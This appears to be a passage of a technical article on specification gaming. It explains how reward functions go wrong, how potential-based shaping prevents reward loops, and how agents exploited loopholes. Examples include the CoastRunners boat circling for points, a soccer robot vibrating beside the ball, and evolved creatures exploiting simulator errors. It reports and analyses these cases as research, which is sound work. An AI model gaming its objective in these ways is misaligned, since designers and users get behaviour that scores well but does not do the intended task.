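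The people who gave these warnings had only a handful of actual cases to point to. Others were scattered across papers, blog posts and several informal collections. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged these into a public spreadsheet of 30 examples and invited readers to submit more through a form. Contributors then sent in another 20, and by 2020 the list had about 60. Krakovna had drawn on collections by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and estimated that her own share had taken about ten hours.

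Krakovna checked that each submission was a case of specification gaming, and left out those that were merely surprising behaviour or poor solutions. She admitted that the category was somewhat vague. She thought the list was valuable largely because it was long. People who hear of one case tend to reply that the designer could easily have closed that loophole, but this reply is less convincing after fifty cases, each with a different loophole.

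That is a good argument that designers overlook things, but it does not show how often they do. Nobody recorded how many agents people trained without incident over the same years, and sixty cases would be alarming among a few hundred projects but might not be among a million. Contributors also had more reason to submit a funny failure than a dull one. Unnoticed hacks bias the list in the opposite direction, because they cannot appear on it. The list doubled between 2018 and 2020, but perhaps only because more people had heard of the form. To measure a rate, researchers have to fix a set of rewards in advance and report every result. Pan and colleagues later did this, but they made all their proxies wrong on purpose, so their results do not show how often designers fail when they are trying to get the reward right.

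## How a reward comes to be wrong

Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote nine wrong rewards, sorted the errors into three types, and explained the types with an example from road traffic. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, because speeding up burns fuel. Its true reward is a weighted sum of the two.

- Misweighting. The proxy covers the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. If the penalty for acceleration is too small, an agent can shorten commutes at the price of more carbon emissions than the city would accept.
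- Wrong ontology. The proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. Congestion could mean a long average commute or a low average velocity, and the designer picks velocity.
- Wrong scope. The proxy covers only part of the area or time that matters. If monitoring every road costs too much and the city monitors only highways, an agent can earn reward by pushing congestion onto local streets.

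Although a faster car arrives sooner, raising the average velocity of many cars can lengthen their average commute. For example, 19 cars might be driving on a 15-kilometre stretch of highway while one more waits on a ramp to join them. If it merges, everyone slows to 90 km/h and all 20 drivers arrive in 10 minutes. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 drive at 100 km/h and arrive in 9 minutes. The average velocity is 90 km/h with the merge and (19 × 100 + 0) / 20 = 95 km/h without it, so an agent rewarded for average velocity scores higher by leaving one driver on the ramp. This saves the other 19 drivers a minute each, so the average commute gets worse once the stuck driver is delayed by more than 19 minutes. Some of Pan and colleagues' agents learned to hold cars on the ramp.

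### What the designer leaves out

None of the three types is specifically for factors the designer forgot. Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic reward that ignores the political cost of restrictions as wrong ontology, though one could also call it misweighting, with political cost given a weight of zero.

Omissions of this kind are common. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train simulated or real cars. It suggested that a score for a drive should cover progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Each of the ten rewards it studied most closely lacked at least one of these. This count involves some judgement, since some terms, such as a penalty for acceleration, partly cover both fuel and comfort.

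A designer can also remember something and still measure it badly. In a 2021 preprint of the same paper, Knox and colleagues tried to write a reward for progress, starting with the obvious measure, the fraction of the route covered. A taxi that always stops exactly halfway and a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out both score 0.5 on average, but the researchers would much rather use the one that cancels. The 0.5 scores are equal because the measure gives every kilometre the same value, even when the passenger ends up stranded.

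Other hidden assumptions are about the world the agent will act in. For example, in an experiment reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), participants wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, and the agent has to go back to the water to end it. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, and the agent must eat at every step to avoid hunger.

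One participant's reward was 1 for each step with neither hunger nor thirst, 0.5 for a step with just one of them, and −0.05 for a step with both. When food and water are three steps apart, an agent that goes back and forth between them earns roughly 0.6 a step, while one that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns at most 0.5. When food and water are nine steps apart, the agent has a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food. Going back and forth then earns only about 0.4 a step, so the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat. The reward is right only if the food is close to the water, and a designer can't tell this from the reward values alone.

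### Checking a reward before training

Designers can find some errors without training an agent by calculating the return of a few imagined behaviours. Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space, which almost anyone would prefer, with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination.

One of the rewards came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed, and subtracted 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for a collision that destroys the car. On a one-kilometre route, a crash at the halfway point has a return of about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, compared with 0 for staying parked. Of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison, the crash had a higher return than staying parked under seven.

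The other two passed, but ranking a certain crash below staying parked is a low bar. Knox and colleagues therefore also asked how often a car could crash before its expected return fell below that of a parked car. A 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues used a reward for crossing an intersection that gave 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and has a return of 0.8. A crash halfway has a return of −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second time limit has a return of −1. If $p$ is the probability of crossing safely, driving and waiting are equally good when

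$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) = -1$$

This gives $p = 9.1/10.9 \approx 0.835$. Driving therefore earns more than waiting unless the car crashes on at least one trip in six, or about once every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards still favoured driving even if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

They proposed eight checks in all:

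| What the check looks for | Result for the published driving rewards |
|---|---|
| Shaping rewards with no guarantee of safety | 13 of 19 contain shaping rewards |
| Rankings that people would reject | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 tolerate more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Loopholes that agents learn | No blatant ones, but in a racing game the car clung to the middle of the track |
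| Missing considerations | 10 of 10 lack at least one |
| Double counting | No tally |
| Tuning by trial and error | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 |

Under all nine rewards, a safe arrival earns more than a crash, so an agent that can drive well still has reason to do so. The results therefore do not show that the trained cars drove recklessly. The wrong ranking matters when the agent drives badly and not driving would be better. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The returns also depend on assumptions about speeds and routes.

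Designers also have a practical reason to keep collision penalties small. If the penalty is large, an agent that cannot yet drive may learn to stay parked and never practise. Knox and colleagues reply that designers should set the true penalty at a realistic level, start training with a smaller one, and raise it as the agent improves.

### Tuning a reward by watching the agent

All eight teams that described their process worked in much the same way. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained an agent on it, watched what the agent did, and changed the weights or terms until the agent drove well enough. In a survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

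As with the Lego arm, a reward for success alone is often not enough. Training an agent on a more detailed reward is the obvious way to find out whether it helps. Designers usually do this with the algorithm they already have, partly because each new combination of reward and algorithm takes time to train. But every trial tests the reward and the algorithm together. If the agent behaves well, the reward may be right, or it may have a flaw that the algorithm didn't find.

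Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities, most of them PhD students, who had used or studied reinforcement learning in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The researchers checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, a method that computes a nearly optimal policy from the known rules of the world. For 53 per cent of the participants, this policy fell short of the best true score in at least one arrangement of the grid.

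The main cause was how participants chose the reward values. Most (83 per cent) asked how good each situation was compared with the others. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, that being both was worst and should get −1, and that quenching thirst was better than satisfying hunger. The optimal policy under the resulting reward was to drink forever. This participant had set a sensible-looking $R(s,a)$ for each situation but had not considered the visit counts $F^{\pi}(s,a)$. A small reward that the agent can keep collecting forever may add up to more than a large one it can collect only occasionally. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned anything of this sort.

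Many also fitted their reward to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy grids, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of the algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 under an algorithm called DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031, where the score counts steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes of 200 steps. The submitted reward may have suited the participant's own set-up, but its success did not carry over to DDQN.

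The researchers found the same problem in a larger experiment without participants. They trained simple agents on 5,196 rewards, changed one setting of the algorithm, such as the discount factor, and trained them again. The rankings of the rewards before and after the change were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings. They also compared different algorithms on a smaller set of rewards. One reward scored 232,055 under DDQN and 107 under another algorithm, A2C. Thirty further runs with each algorithm narrowed the gap but left it large. These results come from one toy world, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

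Switching to a better algorithm can also expose faults in the reward. Designers who tune by trial and error fix the faults that their current agent reveals and stop when it behaves well, so faults that only a stronger search would find remain. Knox and colleagues suggest that this kind of tuning may be why they found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers. They also suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning, so the remaining faults may surface even within the original project.

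Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that states the task and one that designers can tune freely as a setting of the algorithm. The first stays fixed, so designers can use it to judge any agent, whatever reward it trained on.

### Wrong rewards that help

Keeping two rewards makes sense only if the best reward for training can differ from the true one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a precise form based on evolution. They start from a fitness function $F$, which scores an agent's whole life and plays the part of the true reward. The optimal reward is the one whose learner ends up with the highest expected fitness:

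$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h_r)\right]$$

Here $h_r$ is the life history of an agent that learns from the reward $r$ in a randomly chosen environment. The definition doesn't require $r^{*}$ to resemble $F$, and in animals the two seem to differ. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. They argue that evolution probably made exploration rewarding in itself because it helped animals to reproduce.

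Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea in an earlier version of Hungry Thirsty, where fitness counted only the steps without hunger. They tried 3,240 rewards on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. The best reward gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04 even though fitness ignores thirst. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst included some penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because rewards that put too much weight on quenching thirst kept the agents away from the food. The reward that copied fitness most directly, with a positive value for steps without hunger and zero for all others, did very poorly.

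An ideal learner would not need the penalty, because it would work out for itself that drinking makes eating possible. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim more generally that a well-designed reward can compensate for an agent's limitations even if it differs from the designer's goals. The benefit therefore depends on the agent. When Booth and colleagues compared 107 rewards in their own version of the grid, the true score was the best reward under two of the four algorithms.

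Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied the same question for language models that learn by policy gradient, and divided reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. Their analysis starts from how training changes the probability of each possible answer. A model computes a score for every answer, and a higher score means a higher probability. In the simplest case, the score $\theta_y$ of answer $y$ changes at the rate

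$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the model's average reward. An answer gains if it earns more than the average, and it gains faster if the model already gives it often.

Overrating a common bad answer can stall learning even when the proxy ranks the correct answer first. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 1 per cent of the time, one particular bad answer 20 per cent of the time, and many other bad answers the rest of the time. The true reward is 1 for the correct answer and −1 for all others, but the proxy gives the common bad answer 0.8. The average proxy reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.79 × 1 = −0.62. The correct answer's score then grows at a rate of 0.01 × (1 + 0.62) ≈ 0.016, and the common bad answer's at 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.62) ≈ 0.28, more than 17 times as fast.

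Probabilities add up to 1, so the correct answer becomes less likely as the bad one becomes more likely. Soon the model gives the bad answer almost every time, and the average reward is close to 0.8. The correct answer now earns only 0.2 more than the average, and the model hardly ever produces it, so its score barely moves. Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the correct answer is rare enough at the start. They list the error separately from reward hacking because the policy with the highest proxy reward is still the correct one.

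The same calculation shows how an error in the reward can help. Suppose the common answer is mediocre and deserves 0.8. An accurate reward would cause the same failure. A proxy that wrongly gives this answer −1 prevents it, because the correct answer is then the only one whose score rises.

Shang and colleagues saw this in practice when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a point only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, half points could result in it learning only that one, while it could learn both with the stricter reward. When the instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. Sometimes half points succeeded and the stricter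 reward failed, so a designer cannot choose between the rewards using only the model's starting probabilities of following each instruction. The theory covers a simplified model with a single prompt and exact calculations instead of samples.

Two kinds of reward error are benign. If an answer's wrong reward is below the model's average reward at the start of training, the error usually does no harm, because training lowers the probability of that answer anyway, unless the answer is actually the best one. Errors on very improbable answers also have little effect, because the model almost never gives those answers. But the proof of this applies to a fixed length of training, and the maximum initial probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that length increases, so an error that is harmless in a short run may do harm in a longer one.

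## Extra rewards for progress, and agents that go in circles

Designers often deliberately depart from the true reward by adding shaping rewards, as Popov and colleagues did when their Lego-stacking arm never completed a stack by chance. The chance of finding a solution at random falls very quickly as the task gets longer. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four possible actions each time, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in $4^{20}$ attempts, or roughly a trillion. Until its first success, every attempt earns the same reward, so the training algorithm has no information about which actions are better.

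The term "shaping" comes from experimental psychology. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace it to B. F. Skinner, who found he had to reward a rat for any movement towards a lever to train it to push the lever. An animal trainer can stop rewarding the approach once the rat has learned to push, but an agent can keep collecting a shaping reward until somebody removes it from the program.

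### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had an agent learn to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), described the balancing stage for Danish readers. At each step the agent received the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

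The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next action. It also keeps a fading record of recent choices, so that a fall lowers the estimates for the actions that led up to it as well as for the last one. Randløv gives the typical half-life of this record as about 35 steps.

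Balancing needed no shaping reward, because a beginner falls constantly and every fall is informative. But a beginner hardly ever reaches a distant goal, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards it. In their first experiments they did not penalise the agent for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

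They did eventually solve the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal and, according to Harutyunyan and colleagues, proposed that the agent should learn from a hierarchy of reward signals to try to separate the extra rewards from the basic task.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports a similar failure in a soccer robot. Possession matters in soccer, so the robot's designers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. In both cases, the designers rewarded a step towards success that the agent could undo without penalty and then repeat.

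### When circling is worth more than arriving

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on Ng, Harada and Russell's paper, reduces the bicycle problem to four states in a line with a goal at the end. Each move between neighbouring states earns −1, and the last step, into the goal, earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to each of the three forward moves before the last step. Each of these moves now earns −1 + 3 = 2, while a backward move still earns −1.

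An agent in the first state can step forward and back forever. The first two steps earn 2 and then −1, which with discounting makes $2 - \gamma$. The next two steps earn the same amount multiplied by $\gamma^2$, the two after that the same amount multiplied by $\gamma^4$, and so on. The return is the sum of this series:

$$J_{\text{circle}} = (2-\gamma)(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots) = \frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

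An agent that walks straight to the goal has a return of

$$J_{\text{goal}} = 2 + 2\gamma + 2\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^3$$

Which of the two is larger depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor γ | Forward and back forever | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 103 |
| 0.999 | 501 | 106 |

The more weight the agent gives to the future, the more circling is worth compared with reaching the goal. Circling earns the higher return once the discount factor exceeds about 0.995. An engineer who raised the factor from 0.99 to 0.999, hoping that the agent would plan further ahead, would make circling the better strategy without changing the reward. To prevent this at 0.999, the last step would have to earn about 500 instead of 100. With no discounting, no prize for the last step would be big enough, because the return from circling grows without limit.

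Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a larger version, a grid of 20 by 20 squares with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The agent earned a reward at the goal and an extra reward of 1 for every move right or down, while moves left and up carried no penalty. Each episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. In results averaged over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the extra reward got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had discovered a cycle it could repeat. A designer who stopped training early would have had a better agent and might not have noticed the fault.

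### Shaping with a potential

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for going back as much as it earned for going forward. Ng and colleagues turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can represent how close the state is to success. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted change in potential:

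$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potential to a landscape over the states. The agent earns reward for climbing and loses it for coming down.

In the example, let the four states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and let the goal have a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 1$, each of the first three forward moves still gains an extra 3, but a backward move now loses 3. One step forward and one step back earn

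$$(-1 + 3) + (-1 - 3) = -2$$

The extra rewards cancel, which leaves the penalty for two wasted moves. The last step into the goal earns 100 − 9 = 91, because the agent gives up all the potential it has accumulated. The whole trip earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as the −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97 it earns without shaping.

The same cancellation works for a path of any length. Adding up the discounted extra rewards over the first $T$ steps gives

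$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the path ends at a goal with zero potential, the first term on the right is zero. If the path goes on forever and $\gamma$ is below 1, that term shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials are bounded. Either way, the extra rewards over the agent's whole life add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. At $\gamma = 0.999$, stepping forward and back forever is now worth −1,000, and going straight to the goal is worth about 97.

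Klassen presents a proof that works with individual actions and allows for chance. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that this return is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states $s'$ that may follow:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

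Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. Then, inside the average, add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and subtract it again. The subtraction can go inside the maximum, because $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

The two terms after $R$ are the shaping reward $F(s,s')$. Writing $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ for $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ gives

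$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the task with shaping, so $\hat{Q}$ gives the optimal Q-values for that task. In any one state, $\hat{Q}$ and $Q^*$ differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions. The action with the highest value is therefore the same in both tasks, and so is the optimal policy. (When $\gamma = 1$, the proof has to treat the goal separately.)

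Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy, not only the best one. A policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is therefore nearly optimal without it, which matters because training rarely reaches the optimum.

### Hints for the learner

Wiewiora proved that this kind of shaping has the same effect on learning as raising an agent's starting Q-values. The proof compares two agents that learn Q-values. One receives the shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its starting Q-value for every action in state $s$ is higher by $\Phi(s)$. If both go through the same experiences, every experience changes their estimates by the same amount.

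The first step of the four-state example illustrates this with $\gamma = 1$. The agent with shaping starts with all its estimates at 0. It moves forward, earns −1 + 3 and expects 0 afterwards, so its old estimate was too low by 2. The agent without shaping starts with estimates of 0 in the first state and 3 in the second. It earns −1 and expects 3 afterwards, so its old estimate was also too low by 2. The two agents' estimates still differ by each state's potential. Almost all the usual rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, so under these rules the two agents also choose actions with the same probabilities.

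A potential is therefore a set of initial guesses, which the agent can correct through experience. The bicycle's reward for heading towards the goal was not such a guess, because the agent could never have learned from experience that the reward was wrong.

The best potential for a state is the return that an optimal agent would earn from there. A designer who knew these returns would not need the agent to learn, but a rough estimate can still help. Ng and colleagues used a grid in which every step earns a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They set the potential of each square to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 10 steps away has a potential of −12.5.

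They also made a potential for tasks with subgoals. In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal, which made five subgoals in all. If $n$ is the number it has achieved and $t$ is a rough estimate of the steps the whole task takes, the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

With $t = 50$, each flag raises the potential by 10. The agent cannot collect the same flag twice, because the state records which flags it has picked up.

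A poor potential leaves the optimum unchanged but can make it much harder to find. Wiewiora points out that if the starting Q-values are below their optimal level, an agent may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. In deterministic environments, starting values that are too high keep this time polynomial. A designer can therefore satisfy the theorem and still get an agent that learns nothing useful in the time available.

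### Shaping without a potential

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result and described the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

The converse does not mean that other shaping rewards fail in every task. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried one on a standard test in which an agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on top of it. The agent earned extra reward for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. This reward was not derived from a potential, but it did much less harm than the similar reward on the grid. The aim in this task is to keep going for as long as possible, so an agent that repeats a rewarding cycle may be doing what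 the designer wants. The extra reward still changed the optimum, because an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would have earned none of it.

Potentials are also awkward for some kinds of advice, because they describe how good a situation is, whereas an expert often knows which action to take. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. Without discounting, an agent that takes the action in the first state and again in the second gets an extra reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for the first move, so the advice has no effect on that move. Harutyunyan and colleagues solved this by having the agent learn a suitable potential during training from whatever extra reward the expert wrote down. On the 20-by-20 grid, advice that had trapped the other agent in a cycle helped this agent learn faster than it did without advice.

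Designers who know their task well often rely on other safeguards, and robot soccer has many examples. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a team for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition. Their fitness function gave partial credit for getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it in the other team's half and moving at all, then credit for scoring goals, and finally for winning. They scaled these so that each item counted for more than all the earlier ones combined. Getting near the ball could change a player's score by only about a thousandth of a point, while a win was worth 30 points more than a loss. Once a team could score, the partial credit hardly mattered. The team placed in the middle of the entrants, with one win, one loss and one draw.

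This scaling works because each small item has a maximum for the whole game. A small reward at every step is less safe, since it can add up. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave a weight of 1,000 to scoring a goal and 0.05 to the robot's speed towards the ball. Ignoring discounting, a robot that ran at the ball at one metre per second would need 20,000 steps to earn as much as it would from one goal. Whether that gap is large enough to make scoring the better option depends on how long the robot can keep running at the ball without scoring.

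More recent soccer robots still learn from rewards of this sort. The kicking reward in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) increases with the speed of the ball towards the goal. The designers capped it at 6.0 so that the agent could not exploit it with extremely fast kicks. The robot also earns 1 for every time step on which its head camera can see the ball, a reward that on its own would encourage it to stand still and watch the ball.

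*Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) switches rewards on and off according to the skill in use, mainly to keep them from conflicting, since a kick should speed the ball up and a trap should slow it down. The conditions also close some loopholes. For example, the robot earns a reward for standing still only when its commanded speed is close to zero, so it cannot collect that reward by ignoring a command to run. Each of these safeguards works only if the designer foresees a particular way to collect too much reward, whereas a potential rules out every loop, including those nobody foresaw.

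### A boat race that the agent never finished

The theorem compares the reward with shaping to the reward without it. If the original reward was wrong, potential-based shaping preserves the error along with everything else. (Whether a proxy is safe to optimise in place of the true reward is a harder question, with theorems of its own.)

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark that tested learning algorithms on racing games.

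The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and it did not finish the race. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

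The comparison with people needs some care, because they were probably trying to win the race and the agent was not. The points were a reasonable guide for players who already wanted to finish, since anyone who follows the course hits the targets on the way. The targets resemble shaping rewards in this way, although they came from the game's makers and not the researchers. They would have done much less damage if each had appeared only once, because after collecting the three in the lagoon, the agent would have had to move on along the course to find more.

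In OpenAI's case, the score itself was the proxy, so there was no added reward for progress that could have been repaired by basing it on a potential. A potential-based reward for distance along the course might have helped the agent find the finishing line sooner. But over a whole episode it would have added the same amount to every policy's return, so circling in the lagoon would still have earned more than finishing the race. The researchers would have had to change the score to make finishing the better policy.

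Clark and Amodei suggest three ways to replace or supplement the score. The agent could learn by imitating people, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. People could judge the agent's attempts, and a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. They note that this last method could also go wrong, because an agent that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little even when the stakes are higher.

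## Evolved designs that exploit simulators and hardware

Reinforcement learning produced the circling boat, the circling bicycle and the flipped Lego brick, but other kinds of search find the same sort of loophole. Evolutionary algorithms, which imitate breeding, were doing so by the early 1990s. Such an algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, which can be robot bodies, circuits or lists of numbers, and repeats four steps:

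1. Score every candidate with a fitness function.
2. Select the candidates with the highest scores.
3. Copy them.
4. Vary the copies at random, sometimes by combining two parents.

Karl Sims evolved a well-known set of simulated creatures, which he published in 1994. He typically used a population of 300 and kept the best fifth of each generation. Fitter survivors had more offspring, and a run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

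A fitness function usually scores a candidate's whole trial, so it corresponds to the return rather than the reward at each step. It is also the main way researchers specify their aim. A design that exploits a loophole leaves as many descendants as one that gets the same score by doing the task.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published 32 fact-checked anecdotes from researchers in this field, selected from 90 submissions. They call it a "greatest hits" collection, so, like Krakovna's list, it can't show how often such things happen. It does show that they can happen without neural networks. One algorithm designed a system of lenses that was twice as good as designs that earlier researchers had thought were probably optimal, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Other evolved programs passed tests without doing what the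 tests were meant to check.

### Creatures that fell over

Sims built his creatures from blocks connected by joints, with a small network that turned sensor readings into forces at the joints. The body and the network evolved together. To evolve walking, he measured each creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Speed is a good measure of walking only if a creature has no easier way to gain it.

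Sims's creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over. A tall body's potential energy turns into speed as it falls, and some creatures added a somersault to keep going. Sims had to change the test so that measurement began only after each creature had settled on the ground.

When Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that stood still. To fix this, he scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground, but some then evolved into a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air and improved their score almost tenfold. Both measures would have worked for an animal with a fixed body, but the search could change the body too.

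### Energy from bad arithmetic

When Sims selected for swimming speed, the problem was in the simulated physics. His first simulator advanced time in small steps using Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This approximation is close for slow movements but badly wrong for fast ones.

A spring shows how large the error can get. If it swings back and forth $f$ times a second and each step lasts $h$ seconds, every step of the simplest form of Euler's method multiplies the spring's energy by

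$$1 + (2\pi f h)^2$$

A real spring gains no energy from swinging. In a simulation that runs at 1,000 steps a second, a spring that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy over one second, while one that swings ten times a second ends up with about 50 times its starting energy. Some of Sims's creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and used the energy from such errors to swim at unrealistic speeds.

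Nick Cheney and colleagues found a related fault in a simulator for soft robots. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that the robots' undersides sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

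In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favoured low stress on the aircraft and pilot, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator could store the force only up to a certain size, and anything larger rolled over to zero. The evolved software created a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded none, so a landing that would have wrecked the aircraft was scored as perfectly gentle.

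### The oscillator that was a radio

Evolution can also run on real hardware, which avoids simulator errors. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. A computer connected ten transistors in different ways through programmable switches and measured each arrangement's output. Designers normally time an oscillator with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted a circuit without one.

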